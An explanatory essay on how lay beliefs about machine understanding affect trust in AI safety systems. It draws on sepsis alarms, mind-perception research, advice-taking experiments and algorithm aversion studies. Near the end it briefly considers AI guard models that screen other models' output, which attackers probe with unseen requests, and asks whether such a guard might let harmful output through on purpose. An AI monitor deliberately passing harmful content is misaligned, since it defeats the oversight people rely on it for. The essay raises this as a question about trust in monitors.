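# How lay beliefs about machine understanding shape acceptance of AI in safety roles

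## The question, the terms and the kinds of safety role

AI systems now do work in which a mistake can injure or kill. They drive cars, warn hospital staff that a patient is getting worse, forecast floods and screen the output of other AI systems. Most people affected by these systems, and many who work with them, have no technical training, but they still hold beliefs about them. A lay intuition, or folk theory, is what such a person assumes about how a machine works or what it can know. One patient may think that a hospital's warning system understands illness much as a doctor does, while another may think that it only compares numbers with a list. These patients will worry about different mistakes and find different things reassuring. A safety assurance is anything offered as a reason to believe a system is safe enough, such as a test result, a certificate, an explanation or a record of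 past use. Researchers who study lay beliefs about AI try to find out which assurances people believe, and why. Whether those assurances are also good evidence of safety is a separate question, and often a harder one to answer.

### A hospital considers a sepsis alarm

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Fast treatment improves the odds of survival, but the early signs are easy to mistake for flu, so an alarm that checks every patient's record around the clock is appealing. When a hospital is deciding whether to install one, the regulator, the nurses and the patients each want a different kind of proof.

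The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wants to see measured performance. On 30 April 2026 it cleared a sepsis alarm from the company Bayesian Health (FDA, 2026). The software reads 115 items in a patient's electronic record and shows staff a flag when it calculates a high risk. Clearance means that the agency judged the device substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In a study of 7,732 hospital visits, the device flagged 185 of the 233 visits in which the patient had sepsis (79.4%) and raised no flag in 89.5% of the others. The study's target was a 95% confidence interval entirely above 80% on both measures. The device missed that target because the interval on the first measure ran from 74.2% to 84.6%, but the FDA cleared it on "the totality of device performance". Staff should not use the flag alone to decide that a patient has sepsis, and the company has a plan for monitoring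 performance after sale.

Deaths are a more direct measure. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, a news brief from the University of Minnesota, cites a 2022 study of more than 764,000 patient encounters, in which sepsis patients were 18% less likely to die in hospital when clinicians acted on the alerts. That result depended on both the alarm and its users, which is one reason users' beliefs matter to safety.

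Nurses ask about the patient in front of them. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a Nevada nurse, Adam Hart, whose charge nurse told him to give intravenous fluids to an elderly woman because a sepsis alert had fired. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone and refused, fearing that her kidneys could not clear the fluid and that it would end up in her lungs. A doctor stepped in and ordered a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid. The danger came from the treatment that the hospital's protocol attached to the alert, and nothing in the story shows that the alert was wrong about sepsis, so a better accuracy figure would not have helped Hart much. The nurses in the article want alerts that come with reasons and leave the judgement to them, and many said they would welcome a carefully validated tool. *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision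 Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* (Silvestri, Kmiec and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with six nurses and nine other clinicians in Pennsylvania, who had similar complaints about alerts that fire too often or lack a clear explanation. Many also wanted to know how the developers had built the model.

Patients' requests are less technical. Lazzarino, Borek and colleagues (2025), in *The sepsis journey and where digital alerts can help*, spoke to 16 sepsis survivors and relatives in England, only one of whom had known that hospitals use sepsis alerts. The participants liked the idea and thought patients should be told about it, but they didn't think any algorithm should replace a clinician who has seen the patient. Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026), in *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, asked members of patient councils at nine American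 hospital sites to rate their agreement with a set of statements from 1 to 5. Average agreement was 4.48 that all patients should be told how AI is used in their care, and 1.38 that AI should have sole responsibility for treatment decisions.

The team that built Sepsis Watch, Duke University hospital's own alarm, had to satisfy all these groups and gave them different things. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes how the team won acceptance without trying to explain the model's output. The team compared the alarm with older methods on local data and showed doctors individual cases in which it had succeeded or failed. Clinicians who had helped with the design tried it during a three-month silent period before launch. The team also registered a clinical trial in advance and talked openly about switching the system off if care did not improve. So the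 nurses' request for reasons, though sincere, may not be a fixed condition of acceptance.

### Three safety roles

A safety role is a task in which an AI system's error, or its failure to warn, can cause serious harm. Safety roles come in three kinds, which differ considerably in how people can check on them.

A self-driving car does the dangerous task itself. Its failures happen on the road, where people can count collisions per mile and compare them with a human driver's. Medicine is starting to use machines of this kind too. Scientific American mentions systems that adjust a patient's oxygen flow with little human input, and a pilot program in Utah in which a chatbot renews prescriptions.

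An alarm or guard watches for a danger that comes from somewhere else. The sepsis device is an alarm. A guard may be an AI model that screens a second model's output and blocks whatever looks harmful. Either can miss a case, which nobody may notice at the time, or raise a false alarm, which the person on duty notices at once. When the danger is rare, false alarms outnumber true ones even with a fairly good detector. Let *p* be the share of hospital visits that involve sepsis, *s* the share of those that the device flags, and *c* the share of other visits that it leaves alone. The proportion of flagged visits that really involve sepsis is then

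*sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)).

With the cleared device's figures (*s* = 0.794, *c* = 0.895) and sepsis in 3% of visits, about 19% of flagged patients would have sepsis. If doctors used the same software only on patients they already suspected, and 30% of those had sepsis, the figure would be about 76%. The FDA documents give a lower figure, 11.7%, because they count every flag and treat a flag on a septic patient as false if it falls outside the 24 hours around onset. A nurse who answers these flags will find most of them wrong and may well conclude that the machine knows little about sepsis, although it catches about four in five cases.

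The remaining kind of role belongs to the general-purpose model, which may do tasks as different as writing software and answering medical questions, so no single error rate can summarize its safety. Some of the harms that worry people most have never happened, so there is no record of how often they occur. Someone has to vouch for the model, whether its developer, a government institute or an outside auditor, and members of the public are mostly judging that person or organization.

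### From belief to acceptance

People's beliefs about what a machine is lead them to expect certain failures, so they demand a certain kind of proof and accept or refuse the system depending on whether they get it. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, told Scientific American, "We have five senses, and computers only get input." Anyone who thinks so will expect a hospital alarm to miss patients whose trouble shows in their skin or manner. They will want a person at the bedside to make the final decision, and may accept the alarm on that condition. Someone who believes the software learned from other hospitals' patients will expect it to fail on patients unlike those, and will ask for a local trial.

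Interview studies give this chain some support. *Bridging the Gap*, a review of AI tools that assist clinical decisions, summarises interviews with 17 American clinicians whose trust depended on how understandable and how accurate a system seemed. *Views and Uses of Sepsis Digital Alerts in National Health Service Trusts* cites work in which hospital leaders tended to distrust machine learning more than alerts that follow fixed rules. But these are people's own accounts of why they trust, and people don't always know their own reasons.

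There is also evidence against a tight chain. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses who worked with an earlier version of the Bayesian Health system (*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, 2022). None fully understood the machine learning, and some wrongly assumed that it checked whether measurements had passed set thresholds, but they still used it. Their trust came from watching it work, colleagues' recommendations and validation studies. The paper lists the company among its affiliations, and the hospital had unusually high uptake. Experience can also change the belief, which reverses the direction of the chain. Sendak and colleagues thought that staff at Duke may have given the model too much credence early on and then adjusted. It seems safer to use the chain to decide the order in which to ask questions than to predict behaviour from it.

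### Terms

Stated trust is how much people say they trust a system, for example when a survey respondent rates her trust in a hospital alarm at 4 out of 5. Reliance is what people do with the output, for example when a nurse telephones a doctor because a flag has appeared. Researchers who measure both often find that they don't match. Reliance comes in degrees. Henry and colleagues report that clinicians at five hospitals using the earlier Bayesian Health system entered an evaluation for 89% of alerts, which shows that they looked at them. Changing treatment because of an alert shows greater reliance. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites a study of 362 alerts from another sepsis system, in which 30% of nurses and 9% of providers reported that an alert had prompted a change in management.

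Confidence or reliance is calibrated when it matches how often the system is right. If one flagged patient in five has sepsis, staff who treat a flag as a one-in-five chance are calibrated. In *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) use the standard terms for miscalibration. Overtrust is confidence that a system does not deserve, and undertrust is the rejection of a reliable system. They also distinguish trust, an attitude of the user, from trustworthiness, a property of the system. In their view, calibration requires a reasonably accurate picture of what the system can do and where it fails. That picture need only be functional, so their view is compatible with the case of the clinicians who relied on a model they did not understand. For example, a nurse can learn which patients set off false alarms without knowing any statistics.

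A system is explainable (some authors write "interpretable") when someone can tell people, in terms they understand, how it reached its output. A sepsis flag with a list of the measurements that contributed to it is partly explainable. The Duke team's alarm gave no such explanation, and the team warned staff of this in a one-page fact sheet laid out like a drug label.

A track record is the measured result of a system's past use or testing. For example, the cleared alarm flagged 185 of 233 septic visits. People differ over whose record counts. A senior cardiologist in *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* wanted proof "in our patients and in our hospital". According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, few of the clinicians who must answer for AI tools have seen the tools' validation data.

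Independent assessment is testing, audit or certification by a body that neither builds nor sells the system. A heart patient in *Patients', clinicians' and developers' perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence* wanted something similar, to know that the technology "had been certified", and in polls the wider public wants the same. Independence is a matter of degree. The FDA does not sell sepsis alarms, for example, but the performance figures it considered came from the manufacturer's own submission.

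### How researchers gather the evidence

Opinion polls put the same questions to a large sample, so they can show how common a view is, but they are poor at showing what the view is about. In *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies. They found that small differences in terminology can produce very different answers, and that few surveys repeat the same questions over many years. Most polls also ask about "AI" in general. In Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), 84% of AI experts but only 44% of US adults expected AI to benefit medical care over the next 20 years. Neither group was judging a particular device, and a person could be pessimistic about AI in medicine but still want a hospital to use a sepsis alarm.

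Vignette experiments get closer to a particular decision. Researchers write a short scenario, change one detail at a time and compare the answers. If they assign the versions at random, they can conclude that the detail caused the difference. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, a plan for one such experiment, would have the same Romanian adults judge increasing degrees of AI involvement in facial surgery. According to its review of earlier work, acceptance rises when physicians endorse and explain the system. The weakness of vignettes is that respondents only imagine being patients. They also fill in whatever the scenario leaves out, often with the intuitions that the researcher hopes to measure.

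In a choice experiment people pick between two systems that differ in several respects at once. *Patients' Perspectives on Applications of AI and Personalized Medicine* lists attributes that earlier research found to matter to patients, among them accuracy, the level of explanation, who is responsible for the final decision and how severe the disease is. The usual analysis gives each attribute a weight and adds the weights up into a score *V* for each system. The probability of choosing system A over system B is then

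e^*V*(A) / (e^*V*(A) + e^*V*(B)).

The ratio of two weights measures how much of one attribute people would give up for another, such as how many points of accuracy they would give up for a full explanation. Respondents have to make a trade-off that polls let them avoid. But the method covers only the attributes the researcher lists. Respondents also have no reason to doubt the accuracy figure they are given, whereas in a real hospital that figure comes from someone with an interest in it.

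Advice-taking tasks measure reliance directly. A participant estimates something, sees advice from a machine or a person, and answers again. Researchers divide the change in the answer by the distance between the first answer and the advice. Someone who first says 40, sees 60 and settles on 50 has given the advice a weight of one half. Measuring behaviour is a great advantage, but a wrong answer costs the participant a few pence at most. The questions also need known answers, which makes the task more like a quiz than work in a safety role.

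A citizens' jury is a small group of residents who hear and question witnesses and deliberate, often for several days, before making recommendations. It can show what people conclude once they know more, but not what the public thinks now. Different witnesses might also have led the jury to a different verdict.

Much of the sepsis evidence comes from interviews and focus groups, which help explain why people hold a view but don't measure how common it is. For *Parents' Perspectives on the Use and Development of Predictive AI in Neonatology*, Schuitmaker, Reuvers and colleagues (2026) held discussions with 18 Dutch parents whose babies had been in intensive care. The parents were enthusiastic about a tool that predicts sepsis, yet some feared that doctors would follow it instead of listening to them. A poll would probably not have revealed that fear. But the parents had volunteered through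 a patient organisation, 16 of the 18 were women and half had master's degrees, so we can't tell from this sample how widespread the fear is.

Most studies of lay attitudes to AI concern driving, medicine or quiz questions. Few test how people react to AI that monitors other AI systems, so we have to reason about that role from similar ones, such as the sepsis alarm. The doctors whom Henry and colleagues interviewed thought it important to examine the patient and confirm an alert themselves, and the developers had designed the software to raise one only after a sign of organ dysfunction. A person who learns that one model has blocked another model's output may have nothing comparable to examine, so the analogy is imperfect.

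## When people say that a machine knows, and whether they then rely on it

People who cannot examine a machine's work have to rely on their beliefs about the machine, such as whether it knows what it is doing. A common worry about humanlike AI is that people will see a mind in it and follow it too readily. Whether people follow a chatbot or an alarm more readily seems to depend on which mental abilities they attribute to it. Many will say that a machine remembers and plans but deny that it feels anything. In the most direct experiment on the subject, only belief in the machine's intelligence was associated with taking more of its advice.

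### Intelligence and experience

In 2007 the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner published a survey about the minds of 13 characters, including a frog, a fetus, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot (Harvard Gazette, *What does it mean to have a mind*, 2007). In the survey, 2,399 people compared the characters in pairs, judging which had more of a given capacity (Science News, *Two dimensions of mind perception*). The capacities fell into two groups, which the psychologists called experience (hunger, fear, pain, pride, joy) and agency (self-control, memory, planning, thought). Researchers who study AI often speak of intelligence instead of agency. Attributing intelligence to a system means judging that it can know, remember, reason or plan, while attributing experience means judging that it can feel or be conscious.

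The two groups come from factor analysis, a family of methods for finding a few patterns behind many correlated ratings. If people who credit a chatbot with hope also tend to credit it with joy, but their ratings of its memory go up and down independently, then hope and joy belong together and memory belongs elsewhere. The variant that Gray's team used, principal component analysis, makes this precise. The researcher rescales the ratings of each capacity to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and then looks for the weighted sum

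*w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₚ*z*ₚ

that varies the most, where the *z*s are the rescaled ratings of *p* capacities and the squares of the weights add up to 1. The total variance is *p*, so a component with variance *λ* accounts for a share *λ*/*p* of it. The researcher then looks for another sum that is uncorrelated with the one already found, and stops when further sums add little. Gray's team had 18 capacities. Their experience component had *λ* = 15.85, which is 88% of the total, and agency had *λ* = 1.46, or 8%. The names are not part of the calculation. A researcher sees that hunger, fear and joy go together and picks a word for them.

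The dimensions a study finds also depend on what varies in its data. Gray's team averaged the answers into one score per character, so their dimensions describe how 13 characters differ, and a different set of characters might have produced other dimensions. When hundreds of people rate a single chatbot, the dimensions describe how the raters differ. Both kinds of study have separated thinking from feeling, but the findings are different, so not every new chatbot survey replicates the 2007 study.

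Psychologists also disagree about the number of dimensions. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (abstract reprinted in MindBlog, 2017) ran four studies and found three components, which they called body, heart and mind. Each mixes experience with agency. *Investigating the Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2023), with 181 participants, found two. The disagreement matters less for machines, because people consistently rate them high on thinking and low on feeling. Stone's *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (2025) surveyed 529 people, who rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots on thinking, but not above adults. On experience, they rated it below everything except robots.

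### Corporations and robots

Before chatbots were common, experimental philosophers asked a similar question about corporations, which have no body or brain of their own. Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people how natural various sentences about an invented company sounded. Knobe reports in Scientific American's *Can a Robot, an Insect or God Be Aware?* that people accepted that Acme Corporation believes its profits will rise, but were reluctant to accept that it is "experiencing great joy". In *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, Sytsma and Machery repeated the test with 51 students, who rated sentences from 1 (weird) to 7 (natural). The sentence that Acme "knows" it can never compete with a rival scored 5.6, while the one saying it is feeling excruciating pain scored 1.6.

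Sytsma and Machery did not think this showed much about consciousness. Their students also found it weird to say that Acme was eating a burrito (1.2), presumably because corporations can't eat. Corporations can't smile or laugh either, so attributing joy to them may sound odd for the same reason. A fair test would compare things that behave alike.

In one study by Bryce Huebner, participants read about a being that acted exactly like a human. It had either a human or a robot body, and either a brain or a computer processor. Participants credited all four versions with beliefs about equally often, but they were more willing to say that the ordinary human felt pain than that any of the other three did. Only about 24 people judged each version, so Huebner could have missed a modest difference in how often they attributed beliefs.

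Sytsma and Machery used a much simpler robot called Jimmy, which has wheels, a camera and two grasping arms and moves a box of the right colour when instructed. Most lay people said that Jimmy saw red but denied that it felt pain. In *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience* (2009), they proposed that ordinary people link subjective experience to valence, meaning whether a state is pleasant or unpleasant for whoever has it. On this account, people accept that a robot can see red because seeing a red box is neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

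Fiala, Arico and Nichols suspected that people had said the robot Jimmy "saw" a colour only because they had no other way to say that it had processed one. When they offered "detected", "located" and "identified" as well, only 7 of 25 people (28%) chose "Jimmy saw green". But only 57% chose the equivalent sentence for Timmy, a human student who had done the same task, which suggests that something was wrong with the question. Sytsma, in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, ran it again and got 42% for Jimmy, and slightly more than half after a small change of wording, from "saw blue" to "saw the blue box". A nurse who agrees that the sepsis alarm "knows" a patient is in danger may likewise mean only that it has detected something, and might have chosen that word if the survey had offered it.

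These experiments support the idea that people grant thinking more readily than feeling, but they contain little about knowledge itself. The only sentence with "knows" was about a corporation, while the robot studies covered believing and seeing. None of the experiments included a question about whether people would rely on the robot.

### Taking advice from something called ChatGPT

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) measured both people's beliefs about a model's mental states and their reliance on its advice. In July and August 2024 they recruited 500 US adults online, matched to the census on age and gender, and kept 410 after exclusions, mostly for failed attention checks. Each participant answered 40 questions such as "Which country has a larger population: Colombia or Germany?", saw an answer attributed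 to ChatGPT, and could then change their own. The advice actually came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, which let the researchers control its accuracy. It was right 62.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as the participants' own first answers (62.7%).

Either before or after the quiz, participants rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on 20 capacities. Ten represented intelligence: attention, choosing, communication, considering, deciding, intelligence, knowing, memory, planning and reasoning. The other ten were emotional states such as happiness, guilt and hope. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for the emotional states. Participants also answered a separate question about whether ChatGPT had conscious experiences; 43% gave the lowest possible answer, and the average was 22.

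The advice contradicted the participant's first answer on 39% of trials, and participants switched to it on 58% of those. To see who switched, the researchers fitted a regression that predicts each person's switching rate (in percent) from that person's average ratings of intelligence, *I*, and experience, *E*:

switching rate = constant + 0.31*I* − 1.04*E* + 0.01*IE*.

The 95% confidence interval is 0.15 to 0.46 for the coefficient on *I* and −2.04 to −0.04 for the coefficient on *E*. The product term is not significantly different from zero. For someone who saw no feeling in ChatGPT, rating its intelligence ten points higher was associated with about three more switches per hundred disagreements.

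The experience coefficient looks much bigger, but the very wide interval suggests that the researchers entered the raw ratings. If so, −1.04 is the slope for a person who rated ChatGPT's intelligence at zero, which would be unusual. At the average intelligence rating, the slope is nearer −0.45, though this figure is rough because the published product term has only two decimals. The researchers describe the relationship as weakly negative and suggest that people may think of an emotional machine as volatile or biased, and therefore as a poor source of facts.

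Belief in ChatGPT's consciousness had no such clear relation to behaviour. Its correlation with switching was −0.10, and a Bayesian test, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured no correlation over a positive one by about 50 to 1. Yet people who saw more consciousness in ChatGPT said they trusted it more. The correlation with stated trust was a weak 0.11 for the quiz advice and 0.25 for ChatGPT generally.

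People who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT reported more trust in it but did not rely on it more, and Colombatto and colleagues offer two possible explanations. First, people who gave high consciousness ratings also tended to see more emotion in ChatGPT and somewhat more intelligence. These beliefs have opposite effects on reliance, so they may cancel out. Second, people may say they trust an unfamiliar machine but act more cautiously. The researchers cite earlier work in which a humanlike agent changed reported trust more than behaviour. Some people may also use the high end of every scale, which would raise their ratings of both consciousness and trust without affecting their answers to factual questions, such as the population of Colombia.

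Stated trust still correlated with switching, at 0.58 when the question was about the quiz and 0.41 when it was about ChatGPT in general. But everyone answered the trust questions at the end of the session, so some participants may have based their answers on what they had just done.

Switching did little for participants' accuracy, which went from 62.7% to 63.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. Those who happened to receive better advice did not follow it more, and the switching rate did not fall as the quiz went on. Participants had little chance to learn, since the only feedback they got was on attention checks. Still, those who attributed more intelligence to the source tended to follow it more, even though it was no more accurate than they were. If the same held in a hospital, nurses who thought an alarm was more intelligent would follow it more often whether or not it was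 accurate, which is the opposite of calibrated reliance.

The study can't isolate the effect of thinking that a machine knows, because "knowing" was one of ten intelligence items that the researchers analysed together. A person who credited ChatGPT with memory and communication but not with knowledge could still have had a high score. The study is also correlational. Seeing intelligence in a machine may well make people take its advice, but a few good experiences with similar products could lead people both to see intelligence in it and to take its advice. People who often used assistants such as Siri and Alexa did take more advice, while frequent users of companion chatbots such as Replika took less and saw more consciousness in ChatGPT. A wrong answer about Colombia also harmed nobody, so the result may not transfer to tasks where mistakes are dangerous. Colombatto and colleagues expect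 that the results might differ by task, and that people might be more willing to take advice about relationships or mental health from a machine they think can feel emotion.

### Changing what people believe

One way around the problem of correlation is to change people's beliefs about a machine and measure whether their reliance on it changes. Older experiments on self-driving cars come close to this. In several that Colombatto and colleagues review, people trusted a car more when it had a name, a gender and a voice, although none of these improved its driving. But a friendly voice may make a car seem cleverer, kinder and more alive at once, so we can't tell which impression increased trust.

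In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) tried to change beliefs with information alone. They assigned 470 US adults without specialist knowledge to watch either no video or one of three videos, each about five minutes long. The first video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. The second presented them as tools and covered the tasks they suit. The third presented them as potential companions with intentions of their own. Participants then rated language models on 40 capacities from 1 to 7. Factor analysis sorted the capacities into three groups this time, because bodily capacities separated from emotional ones.

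The companion video raised the average rating for cognitive capacities to 5.00, against 4.47 in the other groups, and for emotional capacities to 2.15, against 1.62. But its viewers' stated trust in the models' output averaged 4.31 out of 7, compared with 4.77 among people who had watched the tool video, which suggests that believing a machine is intelligent isn't enough to produce trust. This fits Colombatto's regression fairly well, since the companion video had raised attributed emotion by as much as attributed thinking. However, the tool video also spent several minutes on what the models are good at, which could have raised trust regardless of beliefs about minds.

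In August 2025, nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a test of reliance. After watching a video, if they were shown one, participants answered eight hard factual questions with the help of responses from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of the responses were right, and half contradicted themselves. One, for example, stated that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal but later mentioned a complete ban on diving there.

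The companion video again led people to attribute greater capacities to language models, but it did not make them rely on Theta more. Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, and the four groups ranged only from 74% to 77%. Contradictions made a much larger difference. Agreement was 85% when the response was consistent and 62% when it wasn't, falling to 57% among people who had watched the machine video.

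The machine video had not lowered people's opinion of the models' mental capacities, so its viewers seem to have become more alert without coming to think that the model knew less. Perhaps learning how a model produces text makes it easier to imagine the text being wrong. The benefit is modest, though, and the experiment could not show that it makes people more accurate, because half of the contradictory responses were correct by design. Avoiding them did not help in this quiz, even if it usually would elsewhere. Participants were no better at spotting Theta's errors in general. They agreed with it somewhat more often when it was wrong (80%) than when it was right (71%). The researchers, who had chosen questions outside common knowledge, suggest that some participants may have started with mistaken beliefs about the answers.

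Working with Theta's responses also changed what people believed about language models. Among those who had seen the companion video, people who had done the task rated the models' cognitive capacities at 5.41, compared with 5.83 for people who had not yet done it. The drop was similar after the tool video. The clinicians at Duke also seem to have changed their opinion of their alarm as they worked with it. A message may need to be fairly heavy-handed to have any effect. Stone varied whether a news story described ChatGPT in humanlike or computational terms, and found no difference in the mind that readers attributed to it.

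So the experiments provide weaker evidence than the correlations that making a machine seem more intelligent makes people rely on it more. A company that gives its safety monitor a friendly personality may change what customers say about it in surveys without much changing when they override it.

### Who counts as knowing something

Philosophers traditionally analyse knowledge as justified true belief. On this view, Maria knows that a bridge is safe if it is safe, she believes that it is, and she has good grounds for believing it. If ordinary people used "know" this way, "the machine knows" would be a fairly demanding claim, close to a safety assurance.

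In *Justified True Belief revisited*, Fischer, Erhardt and colleagues asked 1,295 US adults to each read 16 short descriptions of a man called Steve and decide whether he knew a scientific claim. The researchers independently varied whether the claim was true, whether Steve was confident or uncertain, and how good his grounds were, from strong scientific evidence to the word of a few political opponents. For each detail, they calculated how much changing it affected the proportion of "he knows" answers, on average, while the other details varied at random.

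Making Steve uncertain lowered the proportion of answers that credited him with knowledge by 42 percentage points, while making the claim false lowered it by only 18. The quality of his grounds made a difference of at most 9 points, and no statistically significant difference for claims about climate change. When Steve was confident, about half of the answers credited him with knowing something that had just been described as false. When he was uncertain, only 31% credited him with knowing a true claim that had strong scientific support.

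We would expect a large effect of confidence from the meaning of "know" in English, because "He is uncertain whether it exists, but he knows it does" is close to a contradiction. The small effect of evidence is harder to explain this way.

Every description in this experiment was about Steve, so nobody judged an AI. A machine also has no obvious equivalent of Steve's conviction, though its answers can be worded more or less confidently. If people judge machines the same way, we should expect them to credit a machine with knowledge when its answers sound confident. There is separate evidence that making a model's answers longer is enough on its own to make people overconfident in them. Judging machines this way would be bad for safety, where we most want to know how good the grounds for an answer are, because these respondents gave the grounds the least weight.

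Philosophers and computer scientists do not agree on whether machines know things either. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) surveyed 105 people for *Defining Knowledge*, about half of them philosophers and a little over a third computer scientists. When asked whether language models know things now, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes. The computer scientists split almost evenly, with 31% saying no and 34% saying yes. More people in both groups thought the models could know things in theory (24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists). Language models have improved a great deal since then, but better models would not necessarily settle the question, because the respondents also disagreed about what knowing is.

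Fierro and colleagues use a question about platypuses to show that whether a model knows something depends on how knowledge is defined. Llama 3, a small open model, correctly answered that platypuses are mammals, but it also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't. If knowledge requires a true belief consistent with everything else one believes, the model did not know that platypuses are mammals. It did know if knowledge requires a true belief and a sound justification, because it could explain step by step why the platypus counts as a mammal even though it lays eggs. It also knew on a pragmatic definition, by which a belief counts as knowledge if it leads to mostly correct predictions about whatever is relevant.

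A hospital buying an alarm might care most about the pragmatic definition. Yet 60% of the philosophers rejected that definition, although the survey's wording may have influenced some of them. An expert who says that a model knows nothing may therefore have no objection to its error rate.

### "It does not understand, so it cannot be trusted with safety"

Many people object to machines in safety roles on roughly the grounds that a machine cannot do the work properly without understanding it. The intensive care nurse who said that computers "only get input" seemed to have something like this in mind. Some indirect survey evidence suggests that the public thinks this way too. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. Most of the US adults thought that an AI system would need subjective experience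 to work as a judge or a therapist. There was no job or ability on the list that most of the researchers thought required it. Subjective experience is not the same as understanding, but the reasoning is similar, because both objections assume that a machine needs a mind to do the work properly.

The argument assumes that the machine does not understand. This is hardly controversial for a simple alarm. For a language model, it depends on what understanding requires, and the split among Fierro's respondents suggests that surveys of experts will not settle that soon. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) sensibly recommends separating what a system observably does from claims about the capacity behind it, and judging one capacity at a time. Neither a fluent answer nor a silly mistake, then, settles whether the assumption is true.

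Even if a machine does not understand its task, concluding that it is unreliable requires another premise, the simplest being that nothing can do a job reliably without understanding it. Smoke alarms are a counterexample. A smoke alarm responds to particles in a small chamber. It does not understand what a fire is and cannot distinguish a burning sofa from burnt toast, but millions of people sleep underneath one. Their reliance is reasonable because smoke is much the same in every house, manufacturers can test the alarm by burning things near it, and a false alarm wakes somebody who does understand fires.

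Defenders of the argument can reply that understanding matters in situations nobody tested. The Nevada nurse who refused to give fluids to a woman with a dialysis catheter could work out what would probably happen without a study of such patients, because the nurse knew what fluid does in a body whose kidneys can't clear it. A system that has only learned which measurements usually precede sepsis has no such knowledge to draw on when a patient is unlike the ones it learned from. Likewise, Llama 3's beliefs about mammals would have worked for most questions but failed for one about a platypus.

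The idea that flexibility is evidence of reason goes back at least to Descartes. Freire and colleagues recount his view that a machine might produce particular words in response to particular prompts, but could never respond appropriately in the endless variety of circumstances that people cope with. Modern language models produce fitting answers to a vast range of questions that nobody prepared them for, so this ability no longer separates people from machines as Descartes thought it would. That doesn't establish whether the models are reliable across that range.

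The improved premise also supports a weaker conclusion. It justifies distrust only where untested situations are common or very dangerous, and where no person who understands the task is there to back up the machine. The premise can be partly tested. If the worry is that a system will fail on unfamiliar patients, its developers can try it on patients from hospitals that contributed no training data, though no set of tests can cover every condition. People who understand a task also fail in new situations, so it is useful to compare the machine's failures there with theirs.

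The strength of the argument therefore depends on the role. It is very weak against a smoke alarm. It has some force against a sepsis alarm, mostly as a reason to keep a nurse at the bedside. It seems strongest against an AI model that guards other AI models, because people who want harmful output deliberately look for requests that the guard has never seen, so untested situations are to be expected. Smoke alarms face no such opponent. A guard that only had a list of forbidden phrases would fail quickly, and it is reasonable to want one that can recognise a harmful request in an unfamiliar form.

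Even if a machine did understand, that would not be enough to earn trust. An accountant who understands the accounts very well can still embezzle. The public seems to have a similar concern about machines with minds. In a survey by Dreksler and Caviola's team, 59% of respondents thought that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it. Before relying on a guard model, we would want to know how often it stops attacks that its developers did not anticipate, and whether it has any tendency to let things through on purpose. Asking whether it understands is a rough way to answer the first question, but it does not help answer the second.

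## When people reject a machine's judgement and when they prefer it

People who doubt a machine's understanding may prefer a person's judgement, even when the machine is at least as accurate. Psychologists call this preference algorithm aversion, where an algorithm can be anything from a short formula to a large AI model. Some experiments have found the opposite, algorithm appreciation, in which people give more weight to a judgement because they think it came from a machine. The papers that popularised the two terms appear to contradict each other, but many participants in the aversion paper had seen the machine make mistakes, while none in the appreciation paper had.

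### Watching a machine make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants in total. In three, participants played a business school admissions officer. They saw facts about a real former applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and estimated how the student had ranked among classmates. In the other two, they estimated where a US state ranked by number of departing airline passengers. The researchers had built a statistical model that made the same forecasts from the same facts.

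In four of the studies, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups before the main task. One group made practice forecasts and saw how far off they were, another saw the model's forecasts and how far off those were, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus. In one of these studies, they chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's.

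The model forecast more accurately than people in every study. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in forecasts about students and 90–97% larger in forecasts about airline passengers. Yet people who had watched the model were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. This was true even of those who saw both the model's forecasts and human ones, 83% of whom had seen the model do better. Watching a person's mistakes had no significant effect on willingness to choose the person. In the largest study, watching the model was linked to lower acceptance even among participants who thought it was more likely than they were to forecast a state exactly right. In this group, 55% of those who had watched the model chose it, compared with 63% of those who hadn't.

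One explanation is that people expect too much of machines. Participants in the largest study who had seen no forecasts thought the model would get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6 right. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites older research in which people often expected algorithms to perform almost perfectly and quickly lost trust in them after even a minor error.

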